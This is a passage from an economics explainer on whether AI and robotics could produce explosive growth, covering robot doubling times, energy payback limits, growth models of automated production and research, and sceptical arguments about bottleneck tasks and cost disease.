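Output can't keep compounding until the next stage, when robot factories build more robot factories. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect these machines to be fast because small things, such as bacteria, generally take less time to build.

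Some people expect the number of robots to double within months from the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes from how quickly an investment in robots would pay for itself that a doubling time measured in months "could well be on the table". This leaves out the time it takes to build factories. Davidson and Hadshar similarly calculate that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. They then lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and a rapidly growing robot industry would have to build and pay for new factories almost at once. Cheap AI labour brings their estimate back down to about a year.

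They expect learning to shorten the doubling time from there. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production to date doubles, a pattern economists call an experience curve. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable curve relating the cost of robots to their production, so they used figures from other sectors. To halve the cost, production has to double one to ten times for chemicals, one to two and a half times for computer hardware, and three times for the economy as a whole. From this range, they judge that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

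Suppose the first doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three of them. Robots then double three times in three years, three times in the next eighteen months, and three times in the nine months after that. There are now 512 times as many as at the start, and the next doubling takes about six weeks. The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall:

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time until robots double in six weeks | Increase in robots by then |
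|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 8-fold |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 512-fold |
| 5 | 8.75 years | about 33,000-fold |

### Whether learning can keep up

Experience curves mostly come from industries that took years to double their output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that when production grows steadily, it is hard to tell whether costs fall because of experience or simply with time. If time matters more, producing ten years' worth of output in one year would not bring ten years' worth of cost reductions.

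The Second World War is a useful test because the armed forces bought weapons for military reasons, not because prices had fallen. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) attributes the fall in the cost of American military goods to production experience and outside technical progress in roughly equal parts. If the same were true of the curves that Davidson and Hadshar use, the growth rate would need about twice as many doublings to double. AI researchers might also speed up the outside progress, which would offset some of the slowdown.

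Other wartime evidence is more encouraging for fast growth. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* found that, among American aircraft plants, government orders raised productivity most in those that were short of capacity. Pressure to expand therefore seems to raise productivity. But the plants had years to learn, and it is uncertain whether engineers or AI systems could learn as much from each doubling if it took only six weeks.

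More robots could even make each robot less productive. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models humanoid robots that help to build more of themselves. The robot population can sustain its own growth only if each robot adds, on average, more than one new robot before it retires. In the paper's equation, growth accelerates if output per robot rises with the number of robots, but if output per robot falls, the number levels off at the point where each robot only replaces itself. The paper uses the simplest form for this effect because nobody has data on it yet.

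Davidson and Hadshar also use living things to estimate the fastest plausible doubling time for robots. They settle on days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, a floating plant that can double in under 48 hours. These examples show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but laboratory fruit flies live on food made for them. A robot economy would have to produce its own steel, chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes such analogies as weak evidence on their own and calls for engineering studies that examine specific technologies and state what AI can do. The only public example it identifies is Binder's study of energy.

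### How energy production caps growth

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce the energy it took to build. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4: Cheap Power*, Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, for a payback time of ten days. If all its energy went into making more panels, the supply of power could grow by a tenth per day at most. In general,

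g ≤ 1 / payback time

A payback time of ten days therefore rules out doubling in less than about seven days, even if everything except energy is free.

An economy that runs on today's solar panels could not double every four to eight months. Counting the whole supply chain, today's solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 per year. An economy that ran entirely on it would grow at about 0.48 per year, compared with 1.15 for one that burned fossil fuels. Both figures leave out human-only costs and construction delays.

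Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for twenty-five years. Binder designs a system that lasts one year. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, rolls out over the ground and is held down by steel staples. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that can capture most of the light even when extremely thin. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into metal, supply power at night.

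If this system sends its power 1,000 kilometres, its payback time is 10.4 days. The panels account for less than two days, the batteries for two, and the cables, converters and transmission lines for the rest. Better processes could shorten the payback time to about three days but no further, because chemistry sets a minimum energy for making each material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum.

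Factories need energy too. A smelter that runs for decades spreads the energy that went into it over an enormous amount of metal, but in a fast-growing economy most smelters are only weeks old. Adding the factories makes the payback time 10.4 + 154g days, where g is the growth rate per day. It lengthens as growth speeds up because the factories are then younger. The fastest possible growth satisfies

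g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

This gives g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. If factories held as much equipment as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days without those delays, so the result does not depend on factories holding very little equipment.

The design itself is less certain. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in large-scale production, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Claude helped develop the design and estimated the size of the factories.

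Even if all of it works, doubling every two weeks is the fastest one sector could grow, not a forecast for the whole economy. Binder calculates that completely free energy would raise the growth rate of the fossil-fuelled economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### Chips, land and heat

Robots and chips might limit growth more than power or metals. Binder considers this plausible because robots and chips have long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. An advanced chip now takes about 90 days to pass through the factory, which the third part of the series assumes AI could cut to about 30. Even then, an economy that doubled every 16 days would nearly quadruple in the time it took to make a chip. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the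 supply of precision reducers, a type of gearbox, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. Epoch AI expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

Growth this fast would also run out of room on Earth within months. The world uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, and covering all land with panels would supply about 6,000. Reaching that limit would take a little over eight doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each. Some materials would run short earlier. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskites contain, would run out at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. By the accompanying figures, known copper resources of 1.5 billion tons would be enough for panels on a little over a quarter of the land, although Binder writes that copper would become a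 problem only once panels covered most of it.

The limit on energy also weakens Davidson and Hadshar's argument that growth has plenty of room to accelerate. They start from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion. Over that billionfold increase, their middle estimate of the doubling time falls to a few hours. But mines, factories and power stations have to multiply too, and the world already has many of them. Measured by total energy use, the same 5 percent of sunlight leaves room for only about nine doublings. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in energy use, the doubling time falls from a year to about six weeks. If it doubles after every five, the doubling time falls only to about three and a half months. Davidson and Hadshar accept that other kinds of capital might improve more slowly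 than robots and hold back growth.

Nuclear power would avoid the shortage of land, but all its energy would end up as extra heat. Davidson and Hadshar warn that the Earth would become uninhabitable if people generated much more energy than it receives from the Sun. Severe warming would begin well before that, since extra heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or nearly 700 times present energy use, would raise temperatures by at least 6°C. Beyond such limits, they expect growth to slow until industry can collect energy and materials in space.

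## What growth theory predicts when production and research are automated

Binder's estimates, like Davidson and Hadshar's, come from adding up machines, materials and energy. Growth models leave out most of that detail, but they can show when growth settles at a higher rate and when it keeps speeding up. In many of them, growth can become explosive once machines can replace workers widely enough. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek work out what happens if AI automates production, research or both.

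### Automating production alone

Output, Y, depends on two inputs in their basic model, AK and BL. K is capital and L is labour, while A and B measure how productive technology makes each of them. Today machines and workers complement each other, but if machines could do everything that workers do, the two inputs would simply add up:

Y = AK + BL

Capital can keep growing but the human workforce can't, so BL soon becomes a negligible part of output. With a savings rate s and depreciation d, capital then grows at

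g = sA − d

This is the one-good formula with A in place of 1/v. Growth is high but constant as long as A stays the same. If technology improved machines by 2 percent a year, sA would double in 35 years. Growth would therefore accelerate, but slowly compared with the initial jump.

Consumption could grow much more slowly than capital. Suppose machines can build machines without help, but making consumer goods still takes people, and output of those goods is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). Consumption then grows at a third of the rate of capital. If capital grew at 0.6 per year, consumption would grow at 0.2 and double in three and a half years. If people were harder to replace than this formula implies, consumption would grow only as fast as technology made workers more productive.

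To allow for scarce natural resources, Trammell and Korinek let them keep a fixed 5 percent of income, which means that doubling everything else raises output by 93 percent. In the long run, growth settles at

g = a/(1 − k)

where a is the rate at which technology improves and k is the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can accumulate. Automation raises k from about 0.33 to 0.95, so the same technical progress supports about thirteen times as much growth. An economy that used to grow at 2 percent a year would grow at about 27 percent. But this depends on resources keeping their small share. Trammell and Korinek note that firms find it hard to replace energy and other resources in the short run and easier over longer periods. An economy that doubled every year or two would have little time to adjust.

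Full automation can happen even if robots never get cheaper. In another of the review's models, a robot always costs the same amount, and wages rise with technology until building a robot is cheaper than hiring a person. Anyone who thinks that machines could do all work at some price, and that wages will keep rising, therefore has reason to expect full automation eventually, but not by any particular date.

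### Why Binder's rate is higher than the one-good rate

With v = 3 and d = 5 percent, the one-good formula gives a continuous rate of 0.28 per year when the economy reinvests everything. Binder's many-sector estimate at current plant hours is 0.61 if labour is free. Both divide output by the capital needed to produce it, and Binder's estimate is higher mainly because an economy that only copies itself needs less capital per dollar of output.

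Much of this is because homes make up a large part of a rich country's capital, but mines and machine shops don't need them. Binder's total of $34 trillion covers firms' capital and the public works they depend on, and is about 1.75 times American GDP in 2017. Shops, hotels and hospitals also mostly drop out as output shifts to capital goods. Construction, which uses little equipment for the amount it produces, expands fourfold.

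The table converts each step into the one-good formula, keeping depreciation at 5 percent throughout.

| Capital counted | Capital-output ratio v | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure used in the one-good example | 3 | 0.28 |
| Whole American capital stock | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| Firms' capital and supporting public works | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| Same, with the fastest-growing mix of industries | 1.5 | 0.61 |
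| Same, with plants at emergency hours | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Same, with robots and computers added | 1.2 | 0.79 |

The split is approximate because equipment wears out faster than homes, so average depreciation would rise as homes dropped out. Longer plant hours make the largest single difference, equivalent to getting 36 percent more output from every plant. If a whole economy could not run at wartime hours, Binder's rate for current hours with robots and computers, 0.56, is more appropriate, and it is still twice the one-good figure.

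### Automating research

Research affects growth through the technology term, A, which from here on stands for the productivity of the whole economy. Its growth rate is

growth of A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for results. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

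The ratio λ/φ matters most. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at about one-third for the American economy as a whole, so research effort has to double about three times for technology to double once. If the researchers are human, technology can therefore grow only about a third as fast as their number in the long run.

Suppose AI does the research but production still needs people. Output then rises in proportion to technology, and so does the capital available for research. A 1 percent improvement in technology speeds up research by λ percent through the extra capital, and slows it by φ percent because ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than φ. If λ is one-third of φ, automated research can't sustain even steady growth when the population is constant. If the population grows, automation raises the long-run growth rate of technology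 only from a third to half of the population growth rate.

Growth could still get a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has also doubled about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale might produce the robots needed to automate production as well.

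If AI helps with both, a better technology also pays for more machines, which produce more output and pay for still more machines. Write output as

Y = A × K^α

where α measures how much output rises with capital. If capital keeps pace with output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1 − α) percent. Research therefore speeds up by λ/(1 − α) percent while ideas become φ percent harder to find. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger, which is the same as

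α + λ/φ > 1

| Role of capital in production | α | Growth accelerates if λ/φ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Labour sets a firm limit on output | 0 | 1 |
| Capital has its present share | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Full automation, with a 5 percent share for natural resources | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Full automation, no resource limit | 1 | 0 |

Bloom's estimate of one-third is well below the first two thresholds and well above the last two. Full automation of production therefore matters most in this theory, because once machines can make everything, almost any useful return to research is enough for growth to keep rising.

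Growth is called hyperbolic when it accelerates like this: output doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real economy could do that, and Trammell and Korinek expect limited resources to hold back output more strongly at some point. The equations are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of growth than its final speed.

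In some growth theories, growth does not accelerate even with unlimited AI researchers. Experiments may have to happen one after another, which would cap the pace of research. Firms may invest less in inventions if competitors make each one obsolete sooner. Research may also need information from ordinary economic activity, and that information would grow only as fast as the economy.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from returns to scale

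Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at the same condition by asking what happens when every input doubles. A second copy of all the world's factories and workers should produce about as much as the first. But the second set of researchers doesn't need to repeat the first set's inventions, so it can work on new ideas that both copies use. Doubling all inputs therefore more than doubles output, and an economy that could build its own workers could exploit this.

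With λ/φ at 0.32, they find that growth accelerates if α is above 0.68. This means doubling all the machines, computers and robots only has to raise output by about 60 percent. They think the returns to capital and labour together are well above that threshold today, though a shortage of land or energy could reduce them.

Their second argument needs no new ideas. If c is the cost of the computing hardware that replaces one worker, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

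c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The hardware for one worker, c, is estimated to cost about $15,000, so a savings rate of 0.2 would be enough. This depends heavily on how much computation the brain performs. If it performs ten times as much as the central estimate, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything. The formula also leaves out robot bodies and depreciation. At a depreciation rate of 30 percent, the required savings rate would be about 0.4.

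Even partial automation could produce a temporary surge in growth. If AI took over 90 percent of tasks, with practically unlimited AI labour to do them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one-half, output could rise a hundredfold. Growth would average at least 30 percent a year if that rise happened within about seventeen years.

Slow automation seems one of the most serious of the nine objections Erdil and Besiroglu consider. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only about 12 percent a year. They reply that the slowest plausible transition takes 30 to 40 years. Growth would then average 26 to 36 percent a year, which is around the threshold, though they expect most of it to come near the end, when the last human tasks are automated.

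They also doubt that regulation would stop explosive growth, because the gains from ignoring it would be enormous. As evidence they cite England, which failed to keep its technology from spreading during the Industrial Revolution even though it banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. But England was trying to keep the machines for itself, so its failure is weak evidence about whether governments could limit a technology's use at home.

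AI systems may also prove too unreliable to work without supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could prevent explosive growth if a quarter of all tasks stayed with humans and other tasks were poor substitutes for those. They are less worried about flawed statistics, physical limits and people's preference for goods and services from other people.

They consider each objection unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth, yet put the overall chance of such growth at only about even, because several small doubts add up and the models have never been tested under conditions like these. Their summary gives these odds for widespread automation and explosive growth both happening by 2100, while their conclusion gives them for explosive growth if near-complete automation occurs. Their analysis supports the second version better, since they make little attempt to estimate whether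 full automation will come.

### The 13 percent result

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find a much lower threshold in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model has several research sectors, including software and computer hardware, and progress in one can help research in the others. Higher output also pays for more research and computing. Growth explodes in the model if these feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

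*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter article by the same four economists, puts the threshold at only 13 percent if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, including ordinary production. Automating 8 percent would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in final goods production, because chip research has had unusually high returns. In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere.

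Crossing the threshold may not change much at first. According to the article, runaway growth in output may take many decades to develop if the feedback is only just strong enough to cause it.

The model also assumes that no task holds back the rest. It combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so more of one task can always make up for less of another. If AI does 13 percent of tasks and people keep doing the others as before, each doubling of AI labour raises output by 9 percent, however many doublings have already happened. A thousandfold increase in AI labour makes the economy about two and a half times as large.

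With an elasticity of one-half, the first doubling still adds 7 percent, but no amount of AI labour can add more than 15 percent. Even if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, the limit would be about 32 percent. The 13 percent threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed elasticity. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which Jones and Tonetti study as "weak links". They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but then the speed of automation matters more than reaching 13 percent.

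It is uncertain whether weak links would last. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns tasks from data produced during ordinary work. In the model, growth becomes explosive if capital also accumulates, even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other, because data never wears out and keeps extending the range of tasks machines can do. Without capital accumulation, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly.

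### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a simulation from the research group Epoch AI. It includes weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6, and connects investment in chips and AI research to the share of tasks AI can do. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that explosive growth requires AI to be able to do 50 to 70 percent of them.

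These results surprised the researchers, so they added obstacles to growth. In one version, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

The standard version of the model implies 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It also implies that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment for the Stargate data-centre project. Adding investor uncertainty and lower rewards for developers to the model reduces initial investment only from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between modelled and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests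 too little in AI. The gap is also evidence against the model, which leaves out robotics and the time firms need to adopt new technology.

Potlogea and Ho recommend moderate confidence. They think it would be a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent. This is a modest conclusion, since almost everyone in the debate falls between those limits.

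### What history can show

The main historical argument is that growth has accelerated before. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek point out that the equations for full automation also describe this period, with population in place of capital. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began having fewer children, and higher output no longer led to a larger workforce. According to Coefficient Giving's report, this is why growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore the link between higher output and a larger workforce.

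This theory explains several facts, including the slower growth of world output as population growth slowed. But the data for early centuries are poor, and researchers disagree about how well a steady acceleration fits them. Some economists think institutions mattered more than population. Even a perfect fit would not show that machines can replace people, which has no historical precedent.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of an unexpected obstacle. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, with one major obstacle, the end of rapid population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another before growth rises tenfold again. An estimate based on only one past case is very weak, and they settle on a lower one.

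Trammell and Korinek report that the economist William Nordhaus's tests for a take-off, updated to 2025, still show no rise in growth and no surge in the share of capital going to information technology. They add that a research-driven acceleration might barely show up in such figures beforehand. If so, the tests can't rule one out, though they also provide no evidence for it.

### How steeply ideas get harder to find

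Estimates of λ/φ differ by more than a factor of ten. Bloom's estimate is about one-third, but part of the apparent decline in research productivity may have come from hiring less able researchers as the profession grew. Correcting for that raises the ratio to about 0.6. AI firms could avoid this drop in ability by copying their best model. In semiconductors the ratio is about 5 if the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, which is unlikely.

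For AI software, Forethought, where Davidson works, concludes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that progress has probably outpaced the growth of research effort, which implies a ratio above 1. AI progress could then accelerate even without more chips. But Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives software improvement alone about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, compared with 80 percent for producing more chips.

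Bloom's data also can't show whether the ratio reflects high values of both λ and φ or low values of both. Ten times as many researchers initially make progress ten times as fast if λ is 1, but only 26 percent faster if λ is 0.1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that limits on parallel research could therefore postpone an explosion that past growth rates seem to predict.

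More researchers may also be a poor substitute for more talented ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research AI produces per unit of computing.

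### AI research by AI in 2026

AI companies now report that their systems speed up their research. Binder writes that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that AI systems have begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics with original proofs. Growth models that treat automated research as a distant possibility are therefore out of date. Davidson and colleagues' scenario, which combines full automation of software research with 5 percent automation elsewhere, has become more plausible.

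These achievements show that AI can do more research tasks, but not how much faster technology improves. A mathematical proof requires no laboratory equipment or clinical trials, and a coding assistant can save hours for a researcher who still has to wait for an experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies limited computing power for experiments and limited training data as constraints that could slow even software research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists have yet to measure. How much the reported speedups accelerate technological progress depends on that return.

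## The case for single-digit growth over the next fifteen years

People at AI companies often predict double-digit growth within about a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to expect an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas quote both predictions and disagree with them. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but they doubt that GDP will follow quickly. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Even their baseline of 4 to 5 percent would be about twice the present growth rate.

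### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept the textbook argument that growth can explode once machines replace scarce labour. But in their view, forecasts of double-digit growth rest on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and do not shift their spending to things that still need human work or scarce materials.
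3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If each of the five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But they aren't independent. AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate most research too, so the chance of both is higher than the product of their separate chances.

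Fast growth may not need all five assumptions either. In Binder's model, the economy doubles about once a year with 2017 production methods and no research, so fast growth doesn't require explosive technological progress if automation is complete. The sceptical case therefore depends mostly on slow or partial automation and on what people buy. Whether firms would find buyers is a separate question about investment.

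Cyberattacks get less attention in this debate, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that if production depends on every link in a chain, an attack that damages one link can be very costly. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

### Moll's bet

Moll has also bet money on slow growth. Under the terms of the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the highest level recorded as of a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

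The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Imas is not part of the bet.

At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll's stake is therefore consistent with thinking it extremely unlikely, but someone who put the chance at 15 percent would also have reason to accept. The odds are even weaker evidence of what the other side believes, because money won on explosive growth would arrive when most people may already be much richer, so even someone who expects such growth has reason to demand generous odds.

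Moll could also win the bet and still be wrong about growth. He would win if the economy grew 12 percent in 2032 or 20 percent in 2036, but both rates exceed the 10 percent that he and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

### Acemoglu's calculation from 2024

The best-known low estimate, by Acemoglu, is now mainly of historical interest, but its method is still in use. Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a task makes up 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 14 percent cheaper, the economy saves 0.14 percent of its costs. Acemoglu added up these savings over all the tasks AI might affect.

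The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out a calculation of how much AI could raise productivity. AI could affect tasks that produce 20 percent of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of the economy. AI would cut labour costs in these tasks by 27 percent. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of their value, so the tasks would become about 14 percent cheaper. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years.

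The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost savings | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

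None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the differences are multiplied together. Neither set of inputs is obviously right, and a small disagreement about each input would produce most of the gap.

Binder rightly objects that Acemoglu essentially froze AI at its 2023 capabilities for ten years, and those capabilities are now long out of date. But updating the inputs would not produce explosive growth. If firms used AI to automate every task and saved the 40 percent that Aghion and Bunel assume, productivity would rise by about 23 percent over ten years. That would add about 2 percentage points a year, taking growth to around 4 percent.

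However, the formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out machines that build more machines. Even if AI made labour free in every task, the formula would give a gain of only 57 percent over ten years, while in the growth models with full automation, output would keep multiplying. The formula is a reasonable guide to what cheaper office work might contribute, but it can't test the claim that a fully automated economy would grow explosively. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model with similar components, and growth reaches 15 percent only in its extreme scenario.

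Acemoglu's estimate of how many tasks AI will affect is low partly because he distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. Shenk explains that an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, depend on context, and it may take years to find out whether someone did them well. Acemoglu expects AI to learn hard tasks slowly and workers to move into them. Korinek replies that difficulty is a continuum and that AI will keep learning harder tasks.

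Examples of what AI can't do tend to become outdated quickly. Shenk wrote in May 2026 that AI and robots struggled to fold laundry, and in August Binder listed laundry among the things they could do. But robots that can fold clothes on camera are still far from being able to do the housework in any home for less than a cleaner charges.

### How bottleneck tasks limit output

A bottleneck task is one that production requires but machines cannot do. Suppose a clinic spends half its working time examining patients and half writing notes. If software makes the notes ten times faster, work that took ten hours takes five and a half, and the clinic can see 82 percent more patients. Even if the notes took no time at all, it could see only twice as many patients as before, because the examinations would take just as long.

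The same figures follow from a standard production formula with two equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

Y = 1 / (0.5/M + 0.5/H)

Here M is the output of the automated tasks, H is the output of the human ones, and both start at 1. If M rises to 10 while H stays the same, Y is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82. If M rises to 100, Y is 1.98. As M grows without limit, Y approaches 2.

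Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and derive a general limit. If machines take over tasks that make up a share s of all costs and do them infinitely well, output rises to at most

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its former level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This holds for σ below 1 and assumes that the output of the remaining tasks stays the same.

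| Share of costs automated | Limit if σ = 0.3 | Limit if σ = 0.5 | Limit if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (roughly half of all labour costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. With that value, infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. Spread over fifteen years, that gain would add only about 1 percentage point to annual growth.

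The choice of elasticity matters a lot. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits, because firms in the data could also change which tasks they automated. But the estimates come from ordinary economic change, and they might not apply if AI could do most office work.

Computers provide more direct evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 percent. That share should have kept growing if computing could easily replace other inputs. Instead, computing became so cheap that its share of total costs fell, as Jones and Tonetti would expect if other tasks held output back. Their source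 dates from 2024, though, so it misses most of the recent boom in data centres. AI could also behave differently from earlier computers, because it keeps extending the range of tasks that machines can do.

### When displaced workers take over the remaining tasks

The limits in the table assume that workers who lose their jobs to machines do nothing else useful. Binder instead assumes that they move to the tasks people still have to do, and estimates that production could grow twentyfold if those were one task in twenty.

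That estimate agrees surprisingly well with Jones and Tonetti's own production function. The function can describe an economy in which people do every task until machines take over 95 percent of them and do those without limit. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if the displaced workers stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, those tasks have twenty times as many workers and output rises about 72-fold. Output would still rise twentyfold if no task could replace any other.

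Bottlenecks would do little to prevent a huge increase in output if machines could do 95 percent of tasks and almost anyone could do the rest, but they would matter much more if machines could do only 50 percent. The main disagreement is about how long it would take to get from 50 to 95 percent.

Binder's estimate covers only physical production. One task in twenty may be a sensible guess for mines, factories and building sites, but care, teaching and other personal services make up a larger share of the whole economy.

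### Cost disease

Personal services can slow measured growth even if they never delay factory production. The economist William Baumol noticed that when productivity rises in manufacturing but not in a service such as nursing, nurses' wages still have to rise, because otherwise nurses would leave for better-paid jobs. Nursing therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call cost disease, and people may spend a growing share of their income on it.

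In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI, treating it as the latest stage of at least two centuries of automation. Growth may depend on what is essential but hard to improve, rather than on what people have become good at making.

The official measure of real GDP growth weights each good by its recent share of spending. Suppose people initially spend half their money on goods that machines make and half on human services. Output of the goods grows 20 percent a year, and output of the services does not grow at all. If people's elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the economy develops as follows:

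| Year | Output of machine-made goods | Share of spending on them | Growth of total output | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 29% | 5.7% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 14% | 2.8% | 1.7 |
| 15 | 15.4 | 6% | 1.2% | 1.9 |

After fifteen years, machines make fifteen times as many goods, but total output has not quite doubled. Measured growth has averaged 4.3 percent a year, even though factory production never slowed. The starting figures are invented, so the closeness to Moll and Imas's baseline is a coincidence, but the example shows how an industrial boom and single-digit GDP growth could occur together.

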